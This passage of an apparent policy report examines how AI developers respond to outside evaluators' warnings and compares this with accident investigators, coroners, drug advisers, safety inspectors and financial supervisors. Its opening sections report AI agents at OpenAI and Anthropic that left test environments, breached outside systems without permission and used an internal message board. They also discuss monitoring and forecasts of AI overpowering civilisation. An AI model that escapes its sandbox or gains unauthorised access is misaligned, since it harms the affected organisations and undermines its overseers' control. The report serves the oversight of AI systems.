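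This policy will cause some unnecessary pauses, but pausing one test for an hour is far less disruptive than postponing a product. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The outside investigators cannot have caused the halt, because OpenAI stopped training the model four days before they arrived. OpenAI says their assessment informed its own analysis, so they may have influenced the later changes, but it is not clear which, if any.

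### Anthropic's own incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. That is about one incident for every 35,000 records, so an evaluator reading a few hundred at random would almost certainly have missed them all.

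Anthropic found these incidents by searching for them after learning from a rival's accident what to look for. Months earlier, METR had warned that agents inside both companies could plausibly go wrong, but such a general warning is much harder to act on than a detailed account of an actual failure.

METR has also been investigating hacking by AI agents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this inquiry as separate from METR's November report on Anthropic. By 5 November, METR had published an investigation of the OpenAI incident but not of Anthropic's. On 30 September, its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate about the Hugging Face attack and similar patterns across the industry.

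### METR's report on the pace of research

METR's report of 5 November 2026 is the closest any evaluator has come to warning, on the basis of a developer's internal data, that the developer's research is moving too fast. A company can fix a bug without giving anything up, but acting on this kind of warning is much harder because the obvious response is to slow down.

From 12 August to 29 October, four METR researchers studied whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. They examined test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, and staff surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic gave them most of what they asked for but withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

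They worried about a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. If progress accelerates enough, a developer may have powerful models before it knows how to control them.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to the results quoted by thezvi, progress on Anthropic's own index, which combines scores from many tests, had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR allows for more uncertainty in its overall judgement and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. At the earlier pace, a year of such progress would have taken about 16 months at the low end and three years at the high end.

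METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. An evaluator with access only to released models would have underestimated the change.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it, mostly by assisting human researchers, but it stressed that this number was highly uncertain. In informal polls, employees said that Anthropic's latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because employees had answered with little thought and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's.

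METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that might slow progress over the next 12 months, and found no significant ones. However, its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information, and it said it was not confident in its latest view.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the headline figure. The index covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look fast. According to Scripps News, METR's researchers disagreed among themselves about some of this. But thezvi says METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so their expectations are unlikely to explain the result.

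### The missing evidence and METR's conflicts

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. The narrower redaction rules that Anthropic agreed on with METR in October apply to a separate project.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

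He has a point, because a full account of what makes Anthropic's research so fast would be useful to every rival. But the same argument would justify withholding the evidence for almost any warning about dangerous progress, and Anthropic benefits commercially from the secrecy. One solution would be to let a second evaluator or a government body read the full report. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena it.

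For now, readers have to trust METR, so its conflicts of interest matter. Mother Jones reports that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its policy to require a researcher in that position to withdraw. No METR employee held shares in Anthropic at the time, but in May METR had acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to people at AI companies.

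Such ties could push the result in either direction. A researcher hoping to work at Anthropic might want to spare it embarrassment. But investors may also see a finding that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before as good news, which matters to a company about to sell shares to the public. McCandlish's comment that many of METR's conclusions matched his own is therefore weaker confirmation than an ordinary admission of fault would be.

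### The August risk report and the threshold

METR (2026) had already questioned Anthropic's reasoning on this subject in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and METR thought it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

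According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its next risk report, in August, that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed. METR reviewed both the public report and a private version, and said on 5 November that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The August report could not have covered the models that Anthropic finished training in September and October, but METR was criticising its account of the acceleration already under way in August.

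thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, another potential check, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

The size of the acceleration matters because Anthropic's safety framework has a capability threshold that applies if the company has observed a dramatic speed-up or expects one. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who was not on the team, read her colleagues' report and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed that threshold already.

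On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

It is unclear what extra duties, if any, the declaration brought in practice. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would soon report on where it stood against its safety framework and announce new safety and security steps. The promise did not include a pause, and METR does not call for one in its central conclusions.

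There is no public evidence that any training, internal use or release at Anthropic slowed because of METR's report. Amodei had called for a slower pace on 12 September, while METR was still at work, yet The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training on another unreleased model in September or October. Employees kept using Claude after the declaration. On 20 November, one of Anthropic's mathematicians announced that he had used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Anthropic could have delayed a training run without telling anyone, but it had publicly called for a slower pace and would have had good reason to mention a delay.

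### OpenAI's figures and the sceptics

Two weeks after METR's report, OpenAI published research on its own progress. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI's research contained richer data and reached a much more modest conclusion. On a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found that its models' rate of improvement had increased only slightly. Its researchers still found AI assistance valuable, and many employees were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day.

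The two findings can both be true, since one company may have accelerated more than the other, but they make it harder to generalise from Anthropic to the whole industry. Outsiders also have to weigh METR's independent assessment, which rests mostly on evidence nobody can check, against OpenAI's assessment of itself, for which it published more evidence.

Sceptics of a runaway feedback loop also argue that the gains of recent years came alongside enormous increases in money and computing power, which may not continue. METR's finding that computing power had not grown at a faster rate than before does not fully answer this, because progress might still slow if the growth stopped. Sceptics also point out that developers usually measure ability in simulated tests, and that the effects can be harder to see in real-world applications. And even if AI becomes much better at research, each further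 advance may be harder to find, so the loop may never run away.

These objections are reasonable against predictions of an imminent explosion in AI abilities, but weaker against METR's narrower claim that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. That claim could be true even if the loop soon slows down.

### Personal warnings

Several people close to the evaluators went much further than METR. Cotra said that some of the evidence, read naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. She expected systems emerging from such a feedback loop to be able to overpower human civilisation. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government.

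METR's central conclusions concern the speed of progress on well-specified tasks at one company. They come with a range and contain no such forecast. Cotra herself agreed that the debate most urgently needed more and better concrete evidence. Mother Jones, which notes that she and Christiano are married, writes that most people who worry about AI takeover expect such extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months.

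Christiano's statement comes closest to describing an imminent danger, but it is not a warning in the sense used here, because it doesn't identify a system or practice that someone could stop. He is also in a very different position from an evaluator because, as a director, he can raise a concern directly with the rest of OpenAI's board.

People may judge METR's estimate by these forecasts, which would be a mistake. If the next six months pass without a catastrophe, critics will probably count this as a false alarm by "the evaluators", and METR's next warning may be less credible as a result. Executives may conflate METR's findings with its employees' opinions even if METR separates them in print.

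### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. It told CNBC (2026) that they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said that working with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

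The two accounts could both be true, since an employee who gives an evaluator confidential information may be both helping a safety investigation and breaking company policy. Judging the case requires knowing what information the researchers passed on, if any, and whether they had permission, and neither is public.

According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. Balesni recalled that in the week of the dismissals, outside evaluators were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, even though Altman had already promised them employee-like access. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

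If that fear is widespread, it could do real damage whatever the reason for the dismissals. An internal team at OpenAI noticed the agents' message board in May, long before the leaders responsible for incidents understood it. An embedded evaluator in regular contact with that team might have heard about the board in time to ask awkward questions. Employees who think such a conversation could get them fired are more likely to keep quiet, or to wait for approval from the managers who have missed the problem.

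### What the dates can show about cause

OpenAI's July halt came before METR and Redwood's investigation, so they did not cause it. METR's report on acceleration cannot have prompted Amodei's September call for a slower pace, because it was published afterward. But METR's researchers had been at Anthropic for a month when he made the call, and conversations with them might have played some part.

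Anthropic's declaration of 10 November is much harder to explain. It came five days after METR's report and concerned the same subject, so METR's influence is plausible. But Anthropic's own published estimates had been rising for weeks, from a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. On the day of METR's report, McCandlish also said that Anthropic would soon announce where it stood against its framework, which suggests that the work was already under way. Anthropic also had legal reasons to disclose risks, because it made the declaration in a document for prospective shareholders.

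Even the five-day gap is misleading, because Anthropic had to read METR's report before publication to redact it, and its staff had met METR's researchers frequently since August. Anthropic's staff could have changed their minds at any point in those weeks without any public record. Drafts of Anthropic's own assessment from before and after those discussions would show whether METR had changed it, but Anthropic has not published them.

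Anthropic has not visibly slowed down, but this does not prove that it disregarded METR. METR gave it an estimate, not a recommendation to stop, and only a month has passed since publication. A fairer test would be a case where an evaluator with the same access told a developer to pause a particular training run and published the developer's answer.

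## Records from other fields: advisers who can only warn and inspectors who can stop work

Outside evaluators have worked inside AI developers only since 2026, so it is too early to know what usually happens after they give a warning. Accident investigators, coroners, drug advisers and safety inspectors have been giving warnings for decades. Some of them can stop a dangerous activity, while others can only advise.

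### The accident investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It then makes recommendations to whoever could prevent the next accident, but it cannot order anyone to follow them. In aviation, the recipient is usually the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control. Recipients may decline a recommendation, but the FAA says it must formally reply and explain what it is or isn't doing, and why. Illinois left this duty to respond out of its AI law.

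The NTSB has issued more than 15,682 recommendations since 1967 and closed 82% of them as "acceptable", according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. That rate makes the arrangement look very effective, but the NTSB itself decides what counts as acceptable. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) also shows a rate between 80.5% and 82.5% in every year from 1988 to 2008. Rates that steady are probably running totals, in which one bad year would barely show.

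The NTSB's success rate varies a lot with the recipient. Its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* counts 113 recommendations closed that year as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90%. (The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page gives lower totals, 67 and 9, but nearly the same rate.) For the FAA alone, the annual report lists nine acceptable and six unacceptable, with another 60 still open after a reply that the NTSB found unsatisfactory. *Up in the Air*, an investigation by Featherston, Sterman and other journalists at InvestigateTV and Indiana University, covers the FAA's record since 2000. It reports that nearly a quarter of the recommendations had been closed as unacceptable or replaced by a new one after another crash, and that fifteen had been open for more than ten years.

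Cost explains much of this. The FAA generally has to show that the benefits of a major new rule justify its cost, while the NTSB doesn't have to do so for its recommendations. Featherston and colleagues found the word "cost" in the correspondence on 90 recommendations where the NTSB had rated the FAA's response unacceptable. One of the recommendations they tracked, from 2016, would require flight data recorders and monitoring on charter and other for-hire flights. At least 19 people, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant, have since died in accidents that led the NTSB to repeat that recommendation.

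A seaplane crash near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killed ten people in 2022. A small lock ring was missing from the controls. The NTSB asked for clearer maintenance instructions, among other things, and the manufacturer rewrote its manual and sent operators a notice. These changes were sensible and cost very little, and the NTSB closed all three recommendations on these points in April 2026.

Even successful recommendations tend to be slow. The NTSB says that closing one "usually takes several years". The only average found for this report dates from around 2010, when News21, a student journalism project, reported that the time to implement a recommendation had risen from 3.4 years to 5.4 over the previous decade. Recipients are not always to blame. The transport department complained to News21 that the NTSB had once asked for a cockpit warning system that nobody knew how to build.

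An easy repair can come before the recommendation. In May 2025, a light rail vehicle in Norristown, Pennsylvania, hit the post at the end of its track. Working with the investigators, the operator cut the approach speed at stations where the track ends from 15 to 5 miles per hour, and the NTSB recorded the change months before its report was due. Similarly, Anthropic fixed a monitoring bug within a day of METR finding it.

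### Twelve years of warnings about a helicopter route

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was on Route 4, which followed the Potomac River under the approach to one of the runways. According to the NTSB (2025), a helicopter at the maximum permitted height of 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below a landing airliner.

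Tower controllers had known for years that this stretch of the route was dangerous. Homendy (2026), the NTSB's chairwoman, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that a working group of controllers proposed moving or closing it after a near collision in 2013. The group repeated the proposal in later years, but the FAA did not act on it, and members recalled little explanation from higher management. The group also asked for the danger spots to be marked on pilots' charts. The FAA refused because "hotspots" was a term for places on the ground.

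The FAA also had plenty of data. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on Route 4 and a neighbouring route came within 1,000 feet of an airplane 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. An automatic system produced 874 reports of possible risks around the airport in three years, but reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the events as a near collision. Other warnings never reached anyone with the authority to decide. In 2023 the facility that directs approaching aircraft asked for fewer arrivals per hour, but its manager told investigators that the request went no higher because it was "too political".

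The NTSB itself had called for aircraft to carry a receiver, ADS-B In, that shows pilots the traffic around them. The FAA had to respond, and in November 2024, two months before the collision, it wrote that current requirements were adequate and that it would not pursue more. Homendy reported that in a simulation, such a receiver would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. The crew's actual system alerted them about 20 seconds before, without giving the helicopter's location.

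Another warning, a conflict alert, went off in the tower less than half a minute before the collision, and the controller reacted in about six seconds. He asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, and they said yes. His instruction to pass behind it did not get through because someone in the helicopter had pressed a microphone button at the same moment. Controllers at the airport heard these alerts often, and researchers estimate that 81% to 87% of them are a nuisance. That is close to the rate in the earlier worked example, where six in seven warnings were false.

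The FAA restricted the Route 4 airspace immediately after the collision. On 11 March the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation to ban helicopters from a stretch of the route whenever airplanes were using the runway whose approach path crossed above it, in either direction. Three days later the FAA removed the stretch from its charts, which Homendy notes was more than the NTSB had asked for. The controllers had waited 12 years for the same change. The NTSB was not the only reason for the faster response, since 67 people had died and the FAA had begun to act before the recommendation arrived. But the NTSB's analysis probably helped to make a temporary restriction permanent.

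The rest has moved more slowly. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) announced 50 further recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Six months later the NTSB complained that "we are no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps". The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that the FAA will not decide whether to change the number of arrivals until after an analysis in 2027. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* says the NTSB has recommended ADS-B In since 2008. Congress is no longer waiting for the FAA to act on it. In November 2026 negotiators from both chambers agreed to require it on civilian aircraft, though The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* says they had yet to settle the rules for military ones.

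Giving the NTSB authority to halt might not have prevented the collision, because the proposal to move the route came from the controllers, who had the knowledge but lacked the NTSB's public voice. Some FAA staff feared retaliation and would speak to investigators only when they had retired or were about to. Former OpenAI employees have said something uncomfortably similar about talking to evaluators.

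### Coroners

A coroner in England and Wales investigates violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. If the investigation shows that other people could die in the same way, the coroner must send a Prevention of Future Deaths report to someone with the power to act, such as a hospital or a minister. Coroners write several hundred of these reports a year. The recipient has 56 days to reply, stating what it has done or plans to do, or why it will do nothing. The coroner cannot order a remedy, and the law sets no penalty for failing to reply.

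Many recipients seem not to reply. France, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines*, examined 704 reports published between 2013 and 2022. They could not find 630 of the 1,245 expected replies (51%) on the official website. Some recipients may have sent replies that never appeared there, so the true share that went unanswered is probably lower. The Chief Coroner has since begun to publish the names of organisations that do not reply.

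A reply also doesn't mean that anything has changed. In 2009 a fire in Lakanal House, a London tower block, killed six people. The coroner wrote to the government in March 2013, under rules that have since been replaced, and asked it to make the official guidance on fire safety in buildings clearer. The minister replied within two months and promised a new edition by 2016 or 2017. The letter would count as a success in a measure of response rates, but the government had not published the new edition by June 2017, when a fire at Grenfell Tower killed 72 people. The revised guidance might not have saved them, and the causes of that fire went well beyond the guidance.

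A coroner has no further role after sending the report. The NTSB keeps every recommendation open until it is satisfied or gives up, and it writes back when it considers a reply inadequate. The NTSB says that in 2025 it made 138 follow-up calls and emails and held 62 meetings about its recommendations. This persistence may explain part of the difference between the two records. The recipients may also matter, since coroners often write to hospitals and local authorities that are short of money.

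### Drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new drug. For difficult cases it can call a committee of outside experts, who hear the evidence in public and vote. These experts resemble AI evaluators more than accident investigators do, because they give their advice before release. One large difference is that the FDA, which they advise, can halt a release and does not profit from the product.

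The FDA usually does what the committees suggest. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*, compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with the FDA's later actions and found that the two agreed in 88% of cases. The average hides a lopsided pattern in votes on new drugs:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | Votes | FDA agreed | FDA did the opposite |
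|---|---|---|---|
| For approval | 147 | 142 (97%) | 5 (3%) |
| Against approval | 60 | 40 (67%) | 20 (33%) |

The FDA went against a third of the committees' warnings but hardly ever against their favorable votes. This is less damning than it looks, because approval sometimes came long after the vote, and the company may have supplied better evidence in between. The FDA also tends to call a committee when a case is close, so reasonable people could disagree with many of these votes. Still, the 67% agreement rate for negative votes is a better measure of what happens to warnings than the 88% rate for all votes.

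The best-known disagreement concerned Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Two large trials had stopped early because the drug seemed not to work, but a fuller analysis of one suggested that a high dose did. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether that trial could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness. Ten members voted no, none voted yes and one was uncertain. The FDA's statisticians were also sceptical.

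In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug on the market if it improves a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Here the measure was the amount of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. The committee had not had a chance to vote on this argument for approval. Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, an author of the comparison of votes and decisions.

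After the committee was overruled, Medicare, the public insurer of older Americans, reviewed the evidence itself and in 2022 agreed to pay for the drug only in clinical trials. Few patients took it, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024. The committee's vote cannot have been the only cause, because Medicare had its own experts and the drug was initially priced at $56,000 a year. Even so, advisers who state their doubts in public may influence another body with power, even if the main decision-maker overrules them.

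### Clearing a dangerous workplace

The law on imminent danger at work is the closest comparison to an evaluator's position in an emergency. Three kinds of inspector can find similar hazards, such as a trench about to collapse on the people digging it, but have quite different powers.

An inspector from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which covers most private workplaces, cannot order workers out of a dangerous trench. The inspector asks the employer to remove the danger or withdraw the workers. If the employer refuses, the inspector posts a notice, warns the workers and recommends that the Secretary of Labor seek a federal court order. A judge can grant a temporary order without hearing the employer, but for no more than five days. If the Secretary refuses to seek an order and has no good reason, workers can go to court themselves.

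Mine inspectors work for the Mine Safety and Health Administration under a 1977 law. If they find an imminent danger, they must determine how far it extends and order the operator to withdraw everyone from that area except those needed to make it safe. Nobody else may go back until an inspector finds that the danger has passed. Inspectors can issue the order even if the operator has broken no rule, and the operator can challenge it later before a special commission.

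A British inspector can serve a prohibition notice under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 to forbid an activity that the inspector believes involves a risk of serious injury, even if the danger is not imminent. The notice can take effect immediately, and ignoring it is a crime. The employer can appeal to a tribunal, but the notice stays in force during the appeal unless the tribunal suspends it.

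| | US workplace inspector | US mine inspector | British inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger required | Death or serious harm before ordinary enforcement could remove the danger | Death or serious harm before anyone could put the problem right | A risk of serious injury |
| What the inspector can do alone | Ask the employer to act and warn the workers | Order people out | Forbid the activity |
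| Who can compel an employer that refuses | A federal court | The inspector | The inspector |
| When the employer can object | Before or within days of an order | Afterwards | Afterwards, normally with the notice still in force |

Inspectors at Britain's Health and Safety Executive routinely use their power to stop work, issuing more than a thousand prohibition notices a year. OSHA makes roughly 34,000 inspections a year and seldom goes to court over an imminent danger. Most American employers will shore up a trench when an inspector tells them it could bury someone, particularly as they face a fine and the workers have heard the warning too. If an employer refuses, OSHA has to go to court, and the workers may spend several more hours in the trench.

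Inspectors who can halt work sometimes do so unnecessarily. In 2013 a British inspector judged that corrosion had made the stairs to the helicopter deck unsafe on one of Chevron's North Sea platforms, and prohibited their use. Chevron then had the metal tested, and it was strong enough. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in the case that a tribunal may consider such later evidence and cancel the notice, even if nobody shows that the inspector acted unreasonably. This seems a sensible way to treat a false alarm, because the company clears its name and the inspector need not be afraid to act on what was visible at the time.

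It is hard to establish whether the stronger powers save lives. Britain has about 0.4 deaths at work per 100,000 workers a year and the United States about 3.5, but the American figure includes road crashes and murders, and the two countries do different kinds of work. In American mines, 242 people died in 1978, the first year under the new law, and 29 in 2020, but by then mining also employed fewer people and used safer machines. Mine inspectors also visit far more often than OSHA's. The law requires them to inspect every underground mine completely at least four times a year, whereas OSHA would need well over a century to visit every workplace it covers once. A comparison of the two agencies therefore cannot separate the effect of the power to stop work from the effect of inspecting more often.

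The best study of inspections and injuries has the same limitation. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared Californian workplaces that the state had randomly chosen for inspection with similar ones it had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces. California's state inspectors can themselves forbid the use of a dangerous machine or area, but the 9.4% is the effect of the whole visit, including advice and fines, and presumably few visits involved such an order.

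Frequent use of the power to stop work doesn't guarantee safety either. In 2009 inspectors issued 48 withdrawal orders at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia for serious violations that the operator knew or should have known about. Each time, the company fixed the immediate problem and went back to work. In April 2010 an explosion there killed 29 miners. An inspector can deal with one bad section of a mine this way, but not with a company that keeps creating new hazards. The 1977 law provided a much stricter regime for mines with a pattern of violations, but regulators had never fully imposed it on any mine.

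### Powers that came too late

Upper Big Branch is one of several disasters in which the authorities had stronger measures than those they used. Another was the collapse of Credit Suisse in March 2023, when its rival bank UBS took it over with help from the Swiss state. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had expressed concerns for years and used many of its broad powers, but never the strongest.

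FINMA's own account, published in December 2023, lists 108 on-site reviews of the bank since 2018, which produced 382 demands for improvement, 113 of them rated high or critical in importance. FINMA had also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank in about ten years. The problems persisted through repeated changes of management. FINMA said afterwards that it lacked some useful intermediate measures, such as the power to fine a bank and clearer rules for holding individual managers responsible. Its most drastic option was to close or break up a bank of global importance, which might have set off the panic it wanted to prevent. Its position resembled that of the television regulator in the theory of escalation, whose only penalty was too drastic to use, although FINMA had more options.

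Silicon Valley Bank failed in the same month, after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, examined the Fed's own conduct in *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had found weaknesses in how it managed its cash and its exposure to rising interest rates. In August 2022 they downgraded it and began to prepare an enforcement agreement, which they still had not finished when the bank failed seven months later.

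The Federal Reserve had the legal power to act here. Barr concluded that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was, and had not made it fix even the problems they did understand. If no one enforces a deadline for fixing a problem, a supervisor's finding is in practice advice. Staff described pressure in the preceding years to collect more evidence before acting. Congress had also relaxed the rules for banks of this size in 2018, and the Federal Reserve had relaxed them further than the law required.

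The clearest case of hesitation over an actual shutdown is the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2001, engineers at another plant found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the reactor lid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of the year, which for Davis-Besse meant shutting down. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the next refuelling at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, but the NRC and FirstEnergy then compromised on a shutdown date of 16 February.

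When workers finally examined the lid, they found cracked tubes and a football-sized hole that nobody had been looking for. Leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, and only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the reactor's cooling water. The plant stayed shut for two years.

The NRC's Inspector General reported in December 2002 that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision. The NRC had also in effect demanded absolute proof of danger, although the law allowed it to act if it lacked reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. No one could get that proof without shutting the plant, because it was inside the lid. FirstEnergy had made matters worse by giving the NRC inaccurate information about its earlier inspections.

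The compromise delayed the inspection by about seven weeks. The hole had been growing for years, so most of it would already have been there if an order had forced the inspection in December. Inspectors' bigger failure was missing the signs much earlier. But the same reasoning could easily recur with AI. A developer that wants to keep a model running can ask an evaluator to prove that the model is dangerous, when the best evidence may come only from pausing the model and examining it.

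These supervisors held back for different reasons. FINMA had to fear the effects of its own strongest measure, the Federal Reserve moved slowly and wanted more evidence, and the NRC gave too much weight to the company's costs. These cases don't show that supervisors rarely use their authority, because disasters lead to inquiries into unused powers, while a halt that works may look like an unnecessary expense. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty, and few people remember it, since no accident followed.

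### How far these records apply to AI

The overall adoption rate can be high even if recipients reject most of the expensive recommendations. Suppose that 80 of every 100 recommendations are cheap and that recipients adopt 95% of those, but only 30% of the 20 expensive ones. The overall rate is then 82%, the same as the NTSB's figure. The real proportions are unknown, but the FAA's poorer record and its frequent objections about cost suggest that recipients do adopt expensive recommendations less often. An audit by the General Accounting Office, which worked for Congress, also suggests this. GAO's *Aviation Safety* looked only at significant recommendations that the NTSB and two other bodies made to the FAA between 1990 and 1994, and found that the FAA had carried out 64% of them by October 1995. Some of the others may have needed more time.

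Asking an AI developer to fix a bug or rewrite part of a system card is like asking for a new page in a maintenance manual, while asking it to hold back a model for three months is more like asking for new equipment in every aircraft. An evaluator could raise its adoption rate by asking for less, so it would be better to publish the results for large and small requests separately.

The harm done by a mistaken halt differs just as much between the fields. A mine inspector who wrongly clears one tunnel for an afternoon delays the company's work there by an afternoon. The NRC was weighing weeks of lost electricity, and FINMA was weighing the stability of a country's banks. Halts in AI would span most of this range. Stopping a single test run at OpenAI in June 2026 would have been closer to clearing the tunnel, while delaying a major release is closer to shutting down a nuclear plant. Experience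 with prohibition notices therefore supports giving evaluators the power to interrupt an experiment more than it supports giving them the power to block a product.

Unlike private evaluators, all the inspectors and supervisors here are public officials. Parliament or Congress gave them their powers, and companies can challenge their decisions before a court or tribunal. A private evaluator with contractual authority to halt work would have none of this unless the contract supplied it. The NTSB and the coroners can also count on a steady budget and need nobody's permission to begin an investigation, unlike most AI evaluators.

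The NTSB makes most of its recommendations after a crash, and mine inspectors know what a bad roof looks like because so many have fallen. But an AI evaluator usually warns about a harm that has never happened, so a developer has some reason to give the warning less weight. The delay at Davis-Besse was harder to excuse because engineers had already found the same cracks elsewhere.

Aviation can learn from near misses as well as crashes, but in Washington nobody responsible was counting them properly. Homendy told Congress that the NTSB wants the FAA to define objectively when two aircraft have come too close, and to keep a public database of every such event. An AI agent that reaches the internet without permission but does no damage is much like a near miss in aviation. Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI's accident prompted it to look.

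## Experiments and natural experiments on audits, publicity and false alarms

Unlike accident records, experiments can show what the recipients of a warning would have done without it, because researchers change the rules for some organisations and compare them with others. Most of the relevant experiments concern pollution, weather or quiz questions, and acting on a warning in them usually cost far less than holding back a major AI model would.

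### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that might pollute heavily must choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when factories neither choose nor pay their auditors.

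Their trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent engineers to repeat a fifth of the measurements without notice, and in the second year they paid accurate auditors more. The other factories kept the existing audit system.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of soot and dust readings were over the limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but measuring a typical textile plant properly would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors presumably measured nothing.

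The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both halves of the trial at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group inflate this figure, and capping their readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

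The auditors had no power over the factories, but the regulator did. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them. It used such measures mainly against the worst offenders. Factories at more than ten times the limit faced a closure warning or disconnection over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for those just above the limit. An honest report was therefore unlikely to bring serious consequences for a factory slightly over the limit.

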